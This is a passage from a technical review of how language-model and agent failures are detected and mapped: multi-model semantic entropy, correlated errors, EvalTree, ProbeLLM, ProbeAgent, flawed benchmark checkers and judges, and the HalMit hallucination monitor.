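Two models with different training may repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Darshan and colleagues found a similar difference between LLaDA and Dream. Both models hallucinated on 347 questions, and on 181 of these LLaDA repeated one wrong answer while Dream's answers varied. For example, when asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

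Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, built a detector on this idea. It divides a fixed number of samples, usually 40, equally among several models, groups all the answers by meaning and computes semantic entropy over the combined set. The most common answer becomes the team's answer. Suppose two models always give a dose as 6 mg per kilogram and a third always gives it as 12 mg per kilogram. Each model's own entropy is zero, but the combined entropy is 0.64 nats.

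They formed teams from 15 models of 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of questions. For 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the AUROC was on average 1.84% higher than that of the team's best member, sampled as many times as the whole team. It was 5.63% higher than the median member's. These are relative gains, so a team would score about 0.76 if its best member scored 0.75, or about 0.79 if its median member did. Of these teams, 92% beat their best member and all beat their median member.

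The gain over the best member is small given how seldom models repeated each other's consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' test. One reason is that a second model can also disagree with a correct answer. Till and colleagues found that weaker models often did this, which raised the entropy of correct answers. Among teams of evenly matched models chosen without regard to strength, only 68% beat their best member. A team can also outvote the one model that knows a specialised fact.

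A team can reduce costs by replacing some of an expensive model's samples with samples from a cheaper one. For an agent, access to the same documents may matter more than cost. If a hospital sends the nurse's question to three other models that lack the agent's documents, their disagreement may only reflect the missing information.

### When the models share an error

If two models give the same wrong answer, comparing them makes the answer look more reliable than it is. Gorbett and colleagues studied this with pairs of models that judged whether fixed claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

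p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims would get past both. If the first model also accepted every false claim that the second accepts, the figure would be 5%. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors, about what the study measured for text outputs, gives 2.1%, about four times the independent rate.

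Across 15 open-weight models and five datasets, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The check with opposite claims caught 30% to 78% of these shared errors, depending on the dataset.

Choosing models from different families helped little. It lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods used classifiers on the models' internal activations, so the result may not carry over exactly to judgements given in text. It is still plausible, because correlation accounts for only part of the overlap in the formula, and a second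 model's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

These results look much worse than the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Two models that both misjudge a true-or-false claim must give the same wrong verdict, whereas they can give different wrong answers to an open question. A second model should therefore be more useful for checking answers to open questions, such as "What is the dose?", than to yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this dose safe?"

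*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Random choice among those options would produce agreement a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, which suggests that better models will not solve the problem of shared wrong answers. But Till and colleagues found that combining models helped more when the models were stronger, perhaps because strong models also repeat their own errors more often when used alone.

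Some errors that models seem to share are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When nearly all models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, a tester should check the key first.

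### Checking against outside sources

Comparing answers cannot expose an error that every answer contains. Finding such an error requires checking the answer against something outside the models, such as a drug reference, a database or, for an agent, the results its tools returned.

This problem matters more in long answers, because a model that invents a clinical trial may go on to invent authors and results to fit. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used web searches to check claims in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a series, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims. Chakrabarti concludes that black-box detectors need an external reference. The study compared average entropy and did not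 measure how many false claims a detector would miss.

Giving the model sources before it answers also helps. Ganesh and colleagues added a search step that put Wikipedia passages into the prompt, and models gave more answers that were both correct and stable. But many stable errors turned into varying ones, because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. This partly helps a monitor, which can detect a varying error by asking again.

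An outside check also fails when its source is out of date, as with the withdrawn guideline.

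## Failure regions and failure modes, and how probes find them

A tester can more easily check answers against an outside source before anyone depends on them. But a list of failures is of limited use by itself. A hospital that learns of 40 wrong answers also needs to find failure regions, so that it knows which other questions are risky, and the vendor needs to find failure modes to know what to repair.

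### Similar inputs and shared causes

The idea of a failure region comes from software testing. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) defines it as a cluster of inputs that make a program fail. If a program takes two numbers, a tester can plot every possible input as a point in a rectangle. The failing points often form a solid block or a narrow strip, and less often lie scattered. A tester who finds one failing input should therefore try nearby inputs. Inputs in a language model agent's failure regions fail often but not always, because the agent can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

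A failure mode can cut across such regions. In the ProbeAgent paper, Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that analyses data but never exports the required CSV file. In another task, the agent queries a database but never exports the required JSON file. The two tasks differ in topic, tools and file format, so a search for similar inputs would probably not connect them. But in both, the agent makes the same mistake of finishing the computation without delivering the result.

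The reverse also happens. Two runs of the same data analysis can both end without a CSV file, one because the agent never tried to save it and the other because the write failed. A reminder to save the file might prevent the omission but would not help with the failed write.

A monitor that has only a new question can use failure regions, as HalMit does when it compares new queries with stored failures. Failure modes are less useful at that point, because a question about sales figures doesn't show that the agent will forget to save its answer. Modes are also harder for an outsider to find. A customer who sees only final answers can map regions, but usually needs the trajectory to learn why a run failed.

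### What counts as similar

Questions in ordinary language, unlike numbers, have no obvious distance between them, so a tester has to choose how to measure their similarity. This choice can reveal or hide a failure region. Suppose the medical agent answers 50 questions about each of 20 drugs. For each drug, five questions require it to calculate a dose from a child's weight. It gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Sorting the results by drug hides the region, because the failure rate is 10% for every drug. Sorting them by the skill required reveals it, because the agent fails all 100 dose calculations and none of the other 900 questions.

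Many tools measure similarity with embeddings, so their results depend on which text they embed. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) embeds a description of the skill each question requires instead of the question itself. A language model writes the descriptions and leaves out the question's specific content. EvalTree then divides the descriptions into smaller and smaller clusters, producing a tree of skills from broad to narrow. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of those that required counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

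EvalTree reports a group as a weakness if its accuracy, and that of every large enough subgroup, is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. A model that is bad only at abstract algebra will therefore not appear to be bad at algebra in general. But testing many groups will produce some false weaknesses. If 200 groups all had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, a test at the 5% level could report about ten of them. Zeng and colleagues do not correct the tests for this and instead suggest allowing for it when choosing the threshold.

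### ProbeLLM: searching for new failures

EvalTree sorts questions already in a benchmark. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, searches for new questions that a model gets wrong. It tests a language model without a harness.

The search starts with benchmark questions that the model has failed and generates new questions in two ways. Broad search (Macro) groups the questions tried so far by topic, picks a typical one from each group, and then asks a second model, the generator, for a question on a different topic. Local search (Micro) changes a detail of an earlier question, such as a name or an attribute, to test whether the model also fails on close variants.

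The generator can search the web and run Python code. It writes only questions with a definite answer, so that the answers can be checked, and it must supply a reference answer with each question. A judge model then compares the tested model's reply with the reference.

Each new question becomes a branch of the question it came from, so the questions form a tree. ProbeLLM explores it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that favours branches that have paid off but keeps trying the others. At each fork, it takes the branch with the highest score:

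score = E/N(branch) + β√(ln N(parent)/N(branch))

N is the number of probes sent through the parent or the branch, and E is the number of the branch's probes that exposed a failure. The first term is the branch's failure rate. The second is a bonus for branches with few probes, and β sets its size. The same rule determines whether to search broadly or locally.

Suppose β is 1 and the parent has had 12 probes. The first branch has 6 failures in 10 probes, so it scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. The second has 1 failure in 2 probes, so it scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61. The search takes the second branch because it is less explored, even though its failure rate is lower. If the model answers the next two questions there correctly, the second branch's score falls to 1.06 and the search returns to the first, which now scores 1.11. If β were 0.1, the search would have chosen the first branch initially, because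 it would have scored 0.65 and the second 0.61.

When the search ends, ProbeLLM groups the failures. A language model first describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer. ProbeLLM then embeds this description together with the question, because embeddings of the questions alone would mostly group the failures by topic. Finally, a clustering algorithm finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures.

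Finally, a language model writes a description of each cluster. It receives a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help keep the description from becoming too broad. For instance, if the tested model gave wrong doses of a drug for children but correct ones for adults, a description based only on the failures might cover adult doses too.

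The paper defines these clusters inconsistently. Its main text defines a failure mode by a shared error mechanism, but its mathematical appendix defines one as a continuous area of inputs with a high average failure rate, which is a failure region. The appendix assumes that every close variant of a failed question also fails with probability at least p. It proves that n independent variants will expose at least one more failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3 and ten variants, that is at least 97%. The proof supports searching near known failures, but it does not show that the failures found there share a cause.

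### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested each of 12 models with 100 probes for each of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. A probe cost less than $0.10 on average, so a full search of 500 probes cost less than $50 per model. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the probes, depending on the model and benchmark. Because the questions came from a search for failures, these rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

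For four of the models, the team also clustered failures on the original benchmarks.

| Model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

ProbeLLM produced more and smaller clusters. When the team clustered equal numbers of benchmark and ProbeLLM failures together, few clusters contained both kinds. This suggests that the search found weaknesses the benchmarks had missed. But the embeddings include the question text, so some clusters may be separate only because the generator's questions differ in style from the benchmarks'.

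The team also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect infers weak topics from a model's poor answers and writes harder questions about them. PAIR was originally a way to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Across the five benchmarks, Llama's error rate was 71% to 90% on ProbeLLM's questions, compared with 38% to 67% on AutoDetect's and 35% to 46% on PAIR's. The clustering left 37% of ProbeLLM's cases ungrouped, compared with 61% of AutoDetect's and 77% of PAIR's.

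Huang and colleagues describe PAIR as a reference point rather than a strict competitor, because its purpose differs. Error rate is also an imperfect measure of a search for varied failures, since a method could score highly by asking variants of one hard question. The tree search has a similar weakness, because its scoring rule rewards each new failure equally, even if it belongs to a cluster that already has many. Only the instruction to change topic, given to the broad search, encourages variety.

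The clusters are only moderately stable. The team repeated the clustering with different settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so in 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. Some clusters also look more like topics than causes. For example, one cluster of GPT-5.2's failures is about hyperfine splitting in a kind of spectroscopy, which identifies where the model fails but not what it does wrong.

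Five annotators confirmed 93.6% of a sample of reference answers and agreed with the judge model on every reply they reviewed. When shown sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, they identified the one that didn't belong 93.3% of the time.

A wrong reference answer can cause a correct reply to be counted as a failure, so the quality of the generator matters. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 failed 32% of them. When the weaker Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, GPT-5.2 failed 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate rose from 31% to 56%. The paper presents these results as evidence that the method works with different generators. But a weaker model would probably not write harder questions, so some of the increase may come from wrong reference answers.

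### ProbeAgent: testing the explanation

In November 2026, a team including some of the same researchers published ProbeAgent, which applies the approach to agents and uses executable tasks as probes. Huang and colleagues began with 14 tasks from 10 benchmarks, including spreadsheet, clinical, legal and customer service work. GPT-5.6 built new tasks that kept each original's question and required outcome but changed its setting or working conditions.

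Each new task has to pass three validity checks. An execution check runs the reference solution and an idle agent, a separate agent reviews the task, and ProbeAgent reads the checker's source code for tests that are hidden or depend on an outside system.

The review was essential because many faulty tasks passed the execution check. In 1,451 rounds of task building, the execution check rejected 349 candidates. The reviewer then rejected another 638, or 58% of those that had passed. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. The execution check could not detect these shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor an idle agent takes them. In 323 rounds the checker did not test the requested outcome, and in 255 it enforced a requirement that the instructions did not mention.

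When an agent fails a valid task, a language model reads the trajectory and proposes an explanation. The explanation covers what the agent did wrong or left out, at what stage, what condition triggered the error, and what would have corrected it. If a report is missing, for example, the explanation might be that the agent didn't save it after finishing the computation, that the task's requirement for a file triggered the error, and that writing the file would have corrected it.

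Such an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, so ProbeAgent tests it on new tasks, called sibling tasks, that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. The CSV analysis might become a JSON database query that still requires the agent to save a file. The same agent attempts each sibling, usually several times, and a judge model decides whether the original error recurred. Failures for other reasons, such as a wrong calculation, do not count. A sibling counts once, even if several of its runs show the error.

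Huang and colleagues proposed 239 explanations, and 119 of them reached this stage before the search budget ran out.

| Verdict | Rule | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least three siblings, and the error recurs in two-thirds or more | 20 |
| Weak | At least three siblings, and the error recurs in fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | At least three siblings, and the error never recurs | 48 |
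| Unverified | Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only 21% met the rule for agent behaviour. This is a strong reason to distrust a diagnosis from a single failed run.

The verdicts are still rough. Suppose an agent makes an error on 30% of its runs and attempts each of three siblings three times. It will make the error at least once on a given sibling 66% of the time, and on at least two of the three siblings 73% of the time. ProbeAgent can therefore label an error "agent behaviour" even though most runs avoid it. If the agent makes the error on 10% of its runs, there is a 39% chance that the error will not appear on any sibling, in which case ProbeAgent will label it task-specific.

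Recurrence also does not prove that the trigger causes the error. An agent that often skips its last step can skip it in every sibling, whatever the supposed trigger is. A tester could check this with matching tasks that leave the trigger out, but ProbeAgent's rule does not require them.

### From explained failures to descriptions

ProbeAgent built 347 environments and collected 1,244 explained failures across 22 agent configurations, which combined 15 models with seven harnesses. It grouped the failures by embedding their explanations rather than the tasks, so a missing CSV file and a missing JSON file could be in the same group. For 536 of the 565 resulting groups, a language model wrote a description that covered every failure in the group and excluded similar ones outside it.

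One description covers eight failures in which an agent transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the closing actions that the task required. Such descriptions are much more specific than ordinary error categories. Sorting 961 failures into eight fixed categories put 264 of them under "incomplete", whereas ProbeAgent divided those 264 among 163 groups.

However, 361 of the 565 groups contain a single failure, so more than half of the descriptions are based on one example. These are candidate failure modes, since no one has seen them recur. Only 33 groups are linked to an explanation with the "agent behaviour" verdict, and 404 have no linked sibling test.

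The number of groups also depends on how strictly the program separates them. One setting sorted the 961 failures into 505 groups. Without the rule that members of a group must resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders, the program produced only 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures. The number of modes is therefore not a good measure of how unreliable an agent is.

To test the descriptions, two annotators each reviewed 30 failures. For each one, they saw the description ProbeAgent assigned and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. The descriptions seem to match what happened in the runs, although the sample is small and the annotators did not test whether the errors would recur.

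A failure mode found in one agent may not appear in another that uses the same model. When Claude Sonnet 5 ran in four harnesses on the same starting tasks, only two of the six possible pairs of harnesses shared any group of failures. The comparison is not exact, because each search went on to build its own tasks and one harness ran out of time on 46% of its runs, compared with 12% to 13% for the others. The result still supports testing each combination of model and harness separately.

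### Invalid probes and mistaken judges

Even after the three checks, some of ProbeAgent's tasks were defective. A manual audit of 20 environments found six with a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format, including one with a wrong answer. Some checkers required an exact field order that the instructions never specified. The team classified 95.0% of 940 failures as substantive and 1.9% as formatting problems, so the defects may have caused few of the recorded failures.

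Widely used benchmarks have similar problems. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the checker rejected its work. Another 4.7% involved broken tasks, such as a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 runs on one benchmark to five of 23 on two others.

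Dong and colleagues reviewed only recorded failures, so they could not measure how often a checker passes bad work. *Veritas* (2026) gave checkers both correct and incorrect solutions to see whether they would reject the former or accept the latter. In the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks made at least one of these errors. Another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses a model as judge, and on 72 of 500 tasks this judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

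A checker can hide a failure region by being too lenient or create a false one by being too strict. False failures are especially common among the tasks that a strong agent still fails, because better agents pass more of the sound tasks but still cannot pass the broken ones. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, some tests required a function name that was not in the instructions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but has also estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

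An automated search can make this worse. If a question has a wrong reference answer, local search will write variants that may repeat the mistake. The model then appears to fail repeatedly, which raises the branch's score and attracts more probes. Sibling tasks carry a similar risk. If the same builder keeps making checkers with an unstated rule about file format, the agent will appear to fail one sibling task after another, and the failures will be wrongly attributed to its behaviour.

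Even random mistakes by a judge distort a map, and they do so most where the agent is reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the success rate that a judge will report as:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here θ is the true success rate, q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose q₁ is 95% and q₀ is 90%. If the medical agent's true failure rate on antifungal doses for children is 30%, the judge will report 30.5%, and about 11% of the reported failures will actually be correct answers. If the true failure rate on common adult doses is 2%, the judge will report 6.7%, and 73% of those reported failures will be correct answers. A developer who looked for a common cause among the adult-dose failures would mostly be studying the judge's mistakes.

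A tester can correct the rate by having people label a sample of answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The sample gives estimates of q₀ and q₁, and the true rate is θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). But the correction does not identify which failures are false, and it can mislead if the judge is worse on some topics than others. A judge that relies on an outdated antifungal guideline will reject correct antifungal doses at a rate much higher than its overall error rate, so the tester would need a labelled sample from each region.

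Removing bad questions can also reveal real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked parts of 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. On most of these benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. But the remaining failures included a clear failure mode in which several models, when asked to name the second of two events, named the first more than 85% of the time.

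Vendrow and colleagues looked for bad questions by inspecting every question that at least one of several models answered differently from the key. This takes much less work than rechecking every question, but it misses any question where the key is wrong and all the models agree with it.

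## HalMit: storing known failures and comparing new queries with them

HalMit is a live monitor that stores questions on which an agent has hallucinated and flags new questions that resemble them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in July in *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents*. A peer-reviewed version appeared that October in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

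HalMit relies on a failure boundary, which separates the questions an agent answers reliably from those it does not. The paper calls this boundary a "generalization bound", which in learning theory means a proved limit on error, but HalMit does not prove one. It collects questions the agent does not answer reliably and treats new questions near them as risky.

Comparing new queries with stored failures could catch errors that the agent makes every time, which repeated sampling misses, because a judge with time to check the answers can find these errors in advance. The monitor can then flag similar questions before the agent replies.

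### Searching one domain

HalMit searches one domain at a time, such as medical treatment. A coordinating program starts by sending the agent ten random questions. GPT-4 judges whether each reply contains a hallucination, and a person reviews the verdict if GPT-4's confidence is below 60%. When a reply contains a hallucination, the program embeds the question, the reply and their context and stores the result in a database.

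Another model, Qwen-max, writes new questions from earlier ones in three ways. The paper illustrates them with a question about whether humans really landed on the moon in 1969:

- Deduction makes the question more specific, for example by asking which technologies made the landing possible.
- Analogy moves to a related subject, such as other events in space exploration that were equally significant.
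- Induction makes the question more general, for example by asking how to assess the reliability of accepted events in the history of space exploration.

Liu and colleagues call this "probabilistic fractal sampling", because a program can draw a fractal by repeatedly applying a few transformations chosen at random. The search needs only the three ways of rewriting a question and a probability for each.

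After a hallucination, the program requests deductions and analogies based on the failed question. After a correct reply, it generates a new random question. Elsewhere the paper describes using all three transformations in every round, so it is unclear when the search uses induction. The program runs many lines of questioning in parallel and stops when hallucinations exceed a set share of all replies (60% in the main experiments).

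### Learning which questions to ask

A small neural network learns how likely each transformation should be. To train it, the program sends each question to the agent K times and calculates the semantic entropy of the answers, Hᵢ. The reward for reaching question i is:

Rᵢ = Hᵢ − Hᵢ₋₁, if none of the K answers contains a hallucination

Rᵢ = |1/Rᵢ₋₁|, if at least one does

The probability of each transformation is its reward divided by the sum of the three rewards. So as long as the agent answers correctly, the search favours questions that make it less consistent.

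The second formula oddly gives alternating high and low rewards to a run of equally useful failures. For example, if entropy rises by 0.2 on a question that the agent answers correctly every time, the reward is 0.2. If the next question produces a hallucination, the reward rises to 1/0.2, or 5. A second consecutive hallucination lowers it back to 0.2, and a third raises it to 5 again.

The formulas also fail in ordinary cases. If entropy falls, the reward is negative and cannot be turned into a valid probability. If entropy stays the same, the reward is zero and the next reciprocal is undefined. A working program would have to handle these cases separately, for instance by replacing the reward with a small positive number.

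Liu and colleagues compared the trained network with a random choice of transformations over the last 30 steps of a search. Entropy rose or held steady at each step with the network but fluctuated with random choice. The network had therefore learned to raise entropy, as its reward encouraged. They did not compare monitors built from the two searches, so the experiment does not show whether the trained network leads to better warnings.

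### Checking a new question

During live use, HalMit embeds each new question and calculates its cosine similarity to every stored failure. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, with 1 meaning they are identical. HalMit first looks for at least three stored failures with a similarity above 0.8.

Suppose a nurse asks for the dose of an antifungal for a child who weighs 20 kg. The three nearest stored failures are also about children's antifungal doses, with similarities of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.83. HalMit calculates their centroid, an average that gives more weight to the more similar failures:

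C = (0.91v₁ + 0.86v₂ + 0.83v₃)/(0.91 + 0.86 + 0.83)

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the embeddings of the three failures. HalMit flags the question if its similarity to C is also above 0.8. In this case the similarity is at least 0.87, so the nurse gets a warning.

The centroid test never changes the result, so this stage only checks whether three stored failures are close enough to the question. With embeddings scaled to length 1, the dot product of the question's embedding and C is a weighted average of the three similarities, so it exceeds 0.8 whenever all three do. C has a length of at most 1, and scaling it up to 1 cannot lower the similarity.

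Now suppose the nurse asks how to switch a patient from antifungal tablets to a drip, and the similarities are 0.84, 0.79 and 0.71. Only one is above 0.8, so HalMit uses semantic entropy. It collects ten answers, which split 6, 3 and 1, giving an entropy of 0.90 nats. The nearest stored failure had an entropy of 0.69, and the highest entropy in the store is 1.50.

The paper's main text and its pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the program, give different rules for the next step. In the main text, HalMit compares the new question's entropy with that of the nearest stored failure, so it would flag the question because 0.90 is more than 0.69. In the pseudocode, HalMit compares it with the highest entropy in the store, so it would let the question through because 0.90 is less than 1.50.

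The rule in the pseudocode becomes less sensitive as the store grows, because each new failure can raise the maximum but never lower it. If one stored question produced ten different answers, no later question with ten samples could exceed its entropy, and the second stage would never raise a flag.

The rule in the main text has a different weakness. It uses the nearest stored failure even if that failure is barely related to the new question. If the nearest failure is a consistent error with zero entropy, any disagreement will trigger a warning.

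When all the answers to a question agree, their entropy is zero. Zero cannot exceed another entropy, so the question passes the second stage under both rules. HalMit can therefore catch a consistent error only if the store already contains three similar failures.

The two versions also differ in smaller ways. The main text requires "more than three" similar failures before the centroid test, while the pseudocode appears to require three. The pseudocode also tests the centroid when there are too few similar failures to calculate one. A programmer would have to resolve these differences, and two reasonable implementations of HalMit could give different warnings.

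### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested HalMit on questions about medical treatment and inherited disease from MedQuAD, which draws on websites of the US National Institutes of Health. They also used questions about New York City and modern history from SQuAD, in which each answer is a passage from a Wikipedia article. The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

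The agents in these tests use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. They answer one question at a time, so the results provide little evidence about agents that take a series of actions to fill in forms or complete long tasks.

The study compared HalMit with three baselines: SelfCheckGPT, a score based on token probabilities, and a model prompted to detect hallucinations. SelfCheckGPT was usually the strongest baseline. The table gives AUROC and F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R).

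| Domain | Model | SelfCheckGPT AUROC | HalMit AUROC | SelfCheckGPT F1 | HalMit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Llama 2 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Treatment | Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Inheritance | Llama 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Inheritance | Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| New York City | Llama 2 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| New York City | Llama 3.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
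| Modern History | Llama 2 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Modern History | Llama 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

HalMit had the higher AUROC in seven of these eight comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of about 0.05. On the other four models, which the team tested only on Treatment, it beat SelfCheckGPT by 0.05 to 0.13. But SelfCheckGPT had the higher F1 in three of the eight comparisons in the table.

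The paper describes New York City as the one domain where SelfCheckGPT outperformed HalMit, and suggests that slang in the questions may be the reason. But the paper's figures for that domain are mixed. HalMit had the higher AUROC on both models, while SelfCheckGPT had a much higher F1 with Llama 2 and slightly higher accuracy with Llama 3.1 (0.86 against 0.84).

The paper does not report the number of test questions or any margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these differences are. If the test had 100 answers, half of them hallucinations, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09, which is larger than most of the gains. It is also unclear what scores the AUROC figures are based on, since the published algorithm returns only a yes-or-no flag.

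Another problem is that the search and the test define hallucination differently. GPT-4 labels the replies during the search, but the test counts a reply as a hallucination if its word overlap with the reference is below 0.5. The overlap is the average of ROUGE-L and a similar score that ignores word order, so a correct answer can count as a hallucination just because it is a full sentence.

The most important missing comparison is between HalMit and semantic entropy alone. HalMit already calculates semantic entropy in its second stage, and Li and colleagues include it alongside SelfCheckGPT in their benchmark. Without this comparison, readers cannot tell how much of HalMit's gain comes from the stored failures and how much from measuring disagreement.

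When Liu and colleagues varied the stopping share from 35% to 65% in the Inheritance domain, accuracy stayed between 0.78 and 0.88, which they take as evidence that the method is robust. The result could also mean that the size of the store hardly matters, either because the first few failures are enough or because the entropy stage accounts for most of the accuracy. Running the monitor with an empty store would help distinguish these explanations.

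The team also tried similarity thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 in the same domain and found the highest accuracy at 0.8, the value used in the main experiments. The Inheritance results may make HalMit look slightly better than it is, because the threshold suits that domain especially well.

### The argument behind the monitor

Even if HalMit's gains are real, whether they carry over to another agent depends on why the method works. The case for using stored failures as warnings has four premises:

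1. An agent's hallucinations lie beyond a boundary that separates them from the questions it answers reliably.
2. This boundary is stable within a domain.
3. The search covers enough of the boundary to represent the rest.
4. Questions close to a stored failure are likely to fail too.

### How sharp the boundary is

A sharp boundary between reliable and unreliable questions should put two questions with the same meaning on the same side. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) by rewording questions from four benchmarks on facts and mathematics. They removed rewordings that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample kept exactly the same meaning. They then gave all the versions to 13 models with random sampling switched off, so that any change in the answer came from the wording.

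Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but verdicts on individual questions were much less stable. Depending on the model and benchmark, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all versions for up to 23% of questions. For up to 47%, at least two versions received different verdicts.

Some of these changes were to or from "not attempted", the third possible verdict on factual questions besides "correct" and "incorrect". GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on 21.8% of questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Only 9.1% of its original answers were correct, and "correct" was the most common verdict for 6.8% of questions. At most 15.9% of questions therefore changed to or from "correct", so at least 5.9% changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted". These changes also matter to a hallucination monitor, because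 declining to answer is not a hallucination.

An agent's failure boundary is therefore better understood as a wide zone in which the agent fails more often. The first premise can still hold in this weaker form, since a warning can be useful without being certain. But a single hallucination is then weak evidence that a question lies in that zone, and HalMit stores a failure without recording how often the agent answers the same question correctly.

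### Stability within a domain

Liu and colleagues based the second premise on a preliminary study of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the semantic entropy of its answers to TruthfulQA questions in six domains: health, nutrition, sociology, law, fiction and the paranormal. Typical entropy differed considerably between domains but was fairly consistent across groups of questions within each domain. They concluded that a tester can find a boundary for a particular domain but not a universal one.

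The first half of this conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study measured how uncertain the answers were overall, not which questions the agent got wrong. Two groups of medical questions could have the same spread of entropy even if the agent failed on antibiotics in one and on vaccines in the other. A store of failures from the first group would then be of little use for the second.

Risk can also vary widely within a domain. Common adult doses and children's antifungal doses both belong to the treatment domain, but the medical agent is far less reliable on the children's doses. A better test would build the store from some subjects within a domain, such as certain diseases, and measure the monitor's performance on others.

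### What the stopping rule measures

The third premise is the least supported because HalMit decides when to stop probing based on yield (the share of probes that expose a hallucination) rather than coverage (the share of the agent's failure regions that the probes have reached).

Suppose the medical agent gets two of the ten starting questions wrong, one about antifungal doses and one about vaccines. The search follows up the antifungal question, and the agent fails on 11 variants in a row. The search has found 13 hallucinations in 21 replies, or 62%, so it stops. It has explored the antifungal failures thoroughly, but it hasn't followed up the vaccine question or found any other failure regions.

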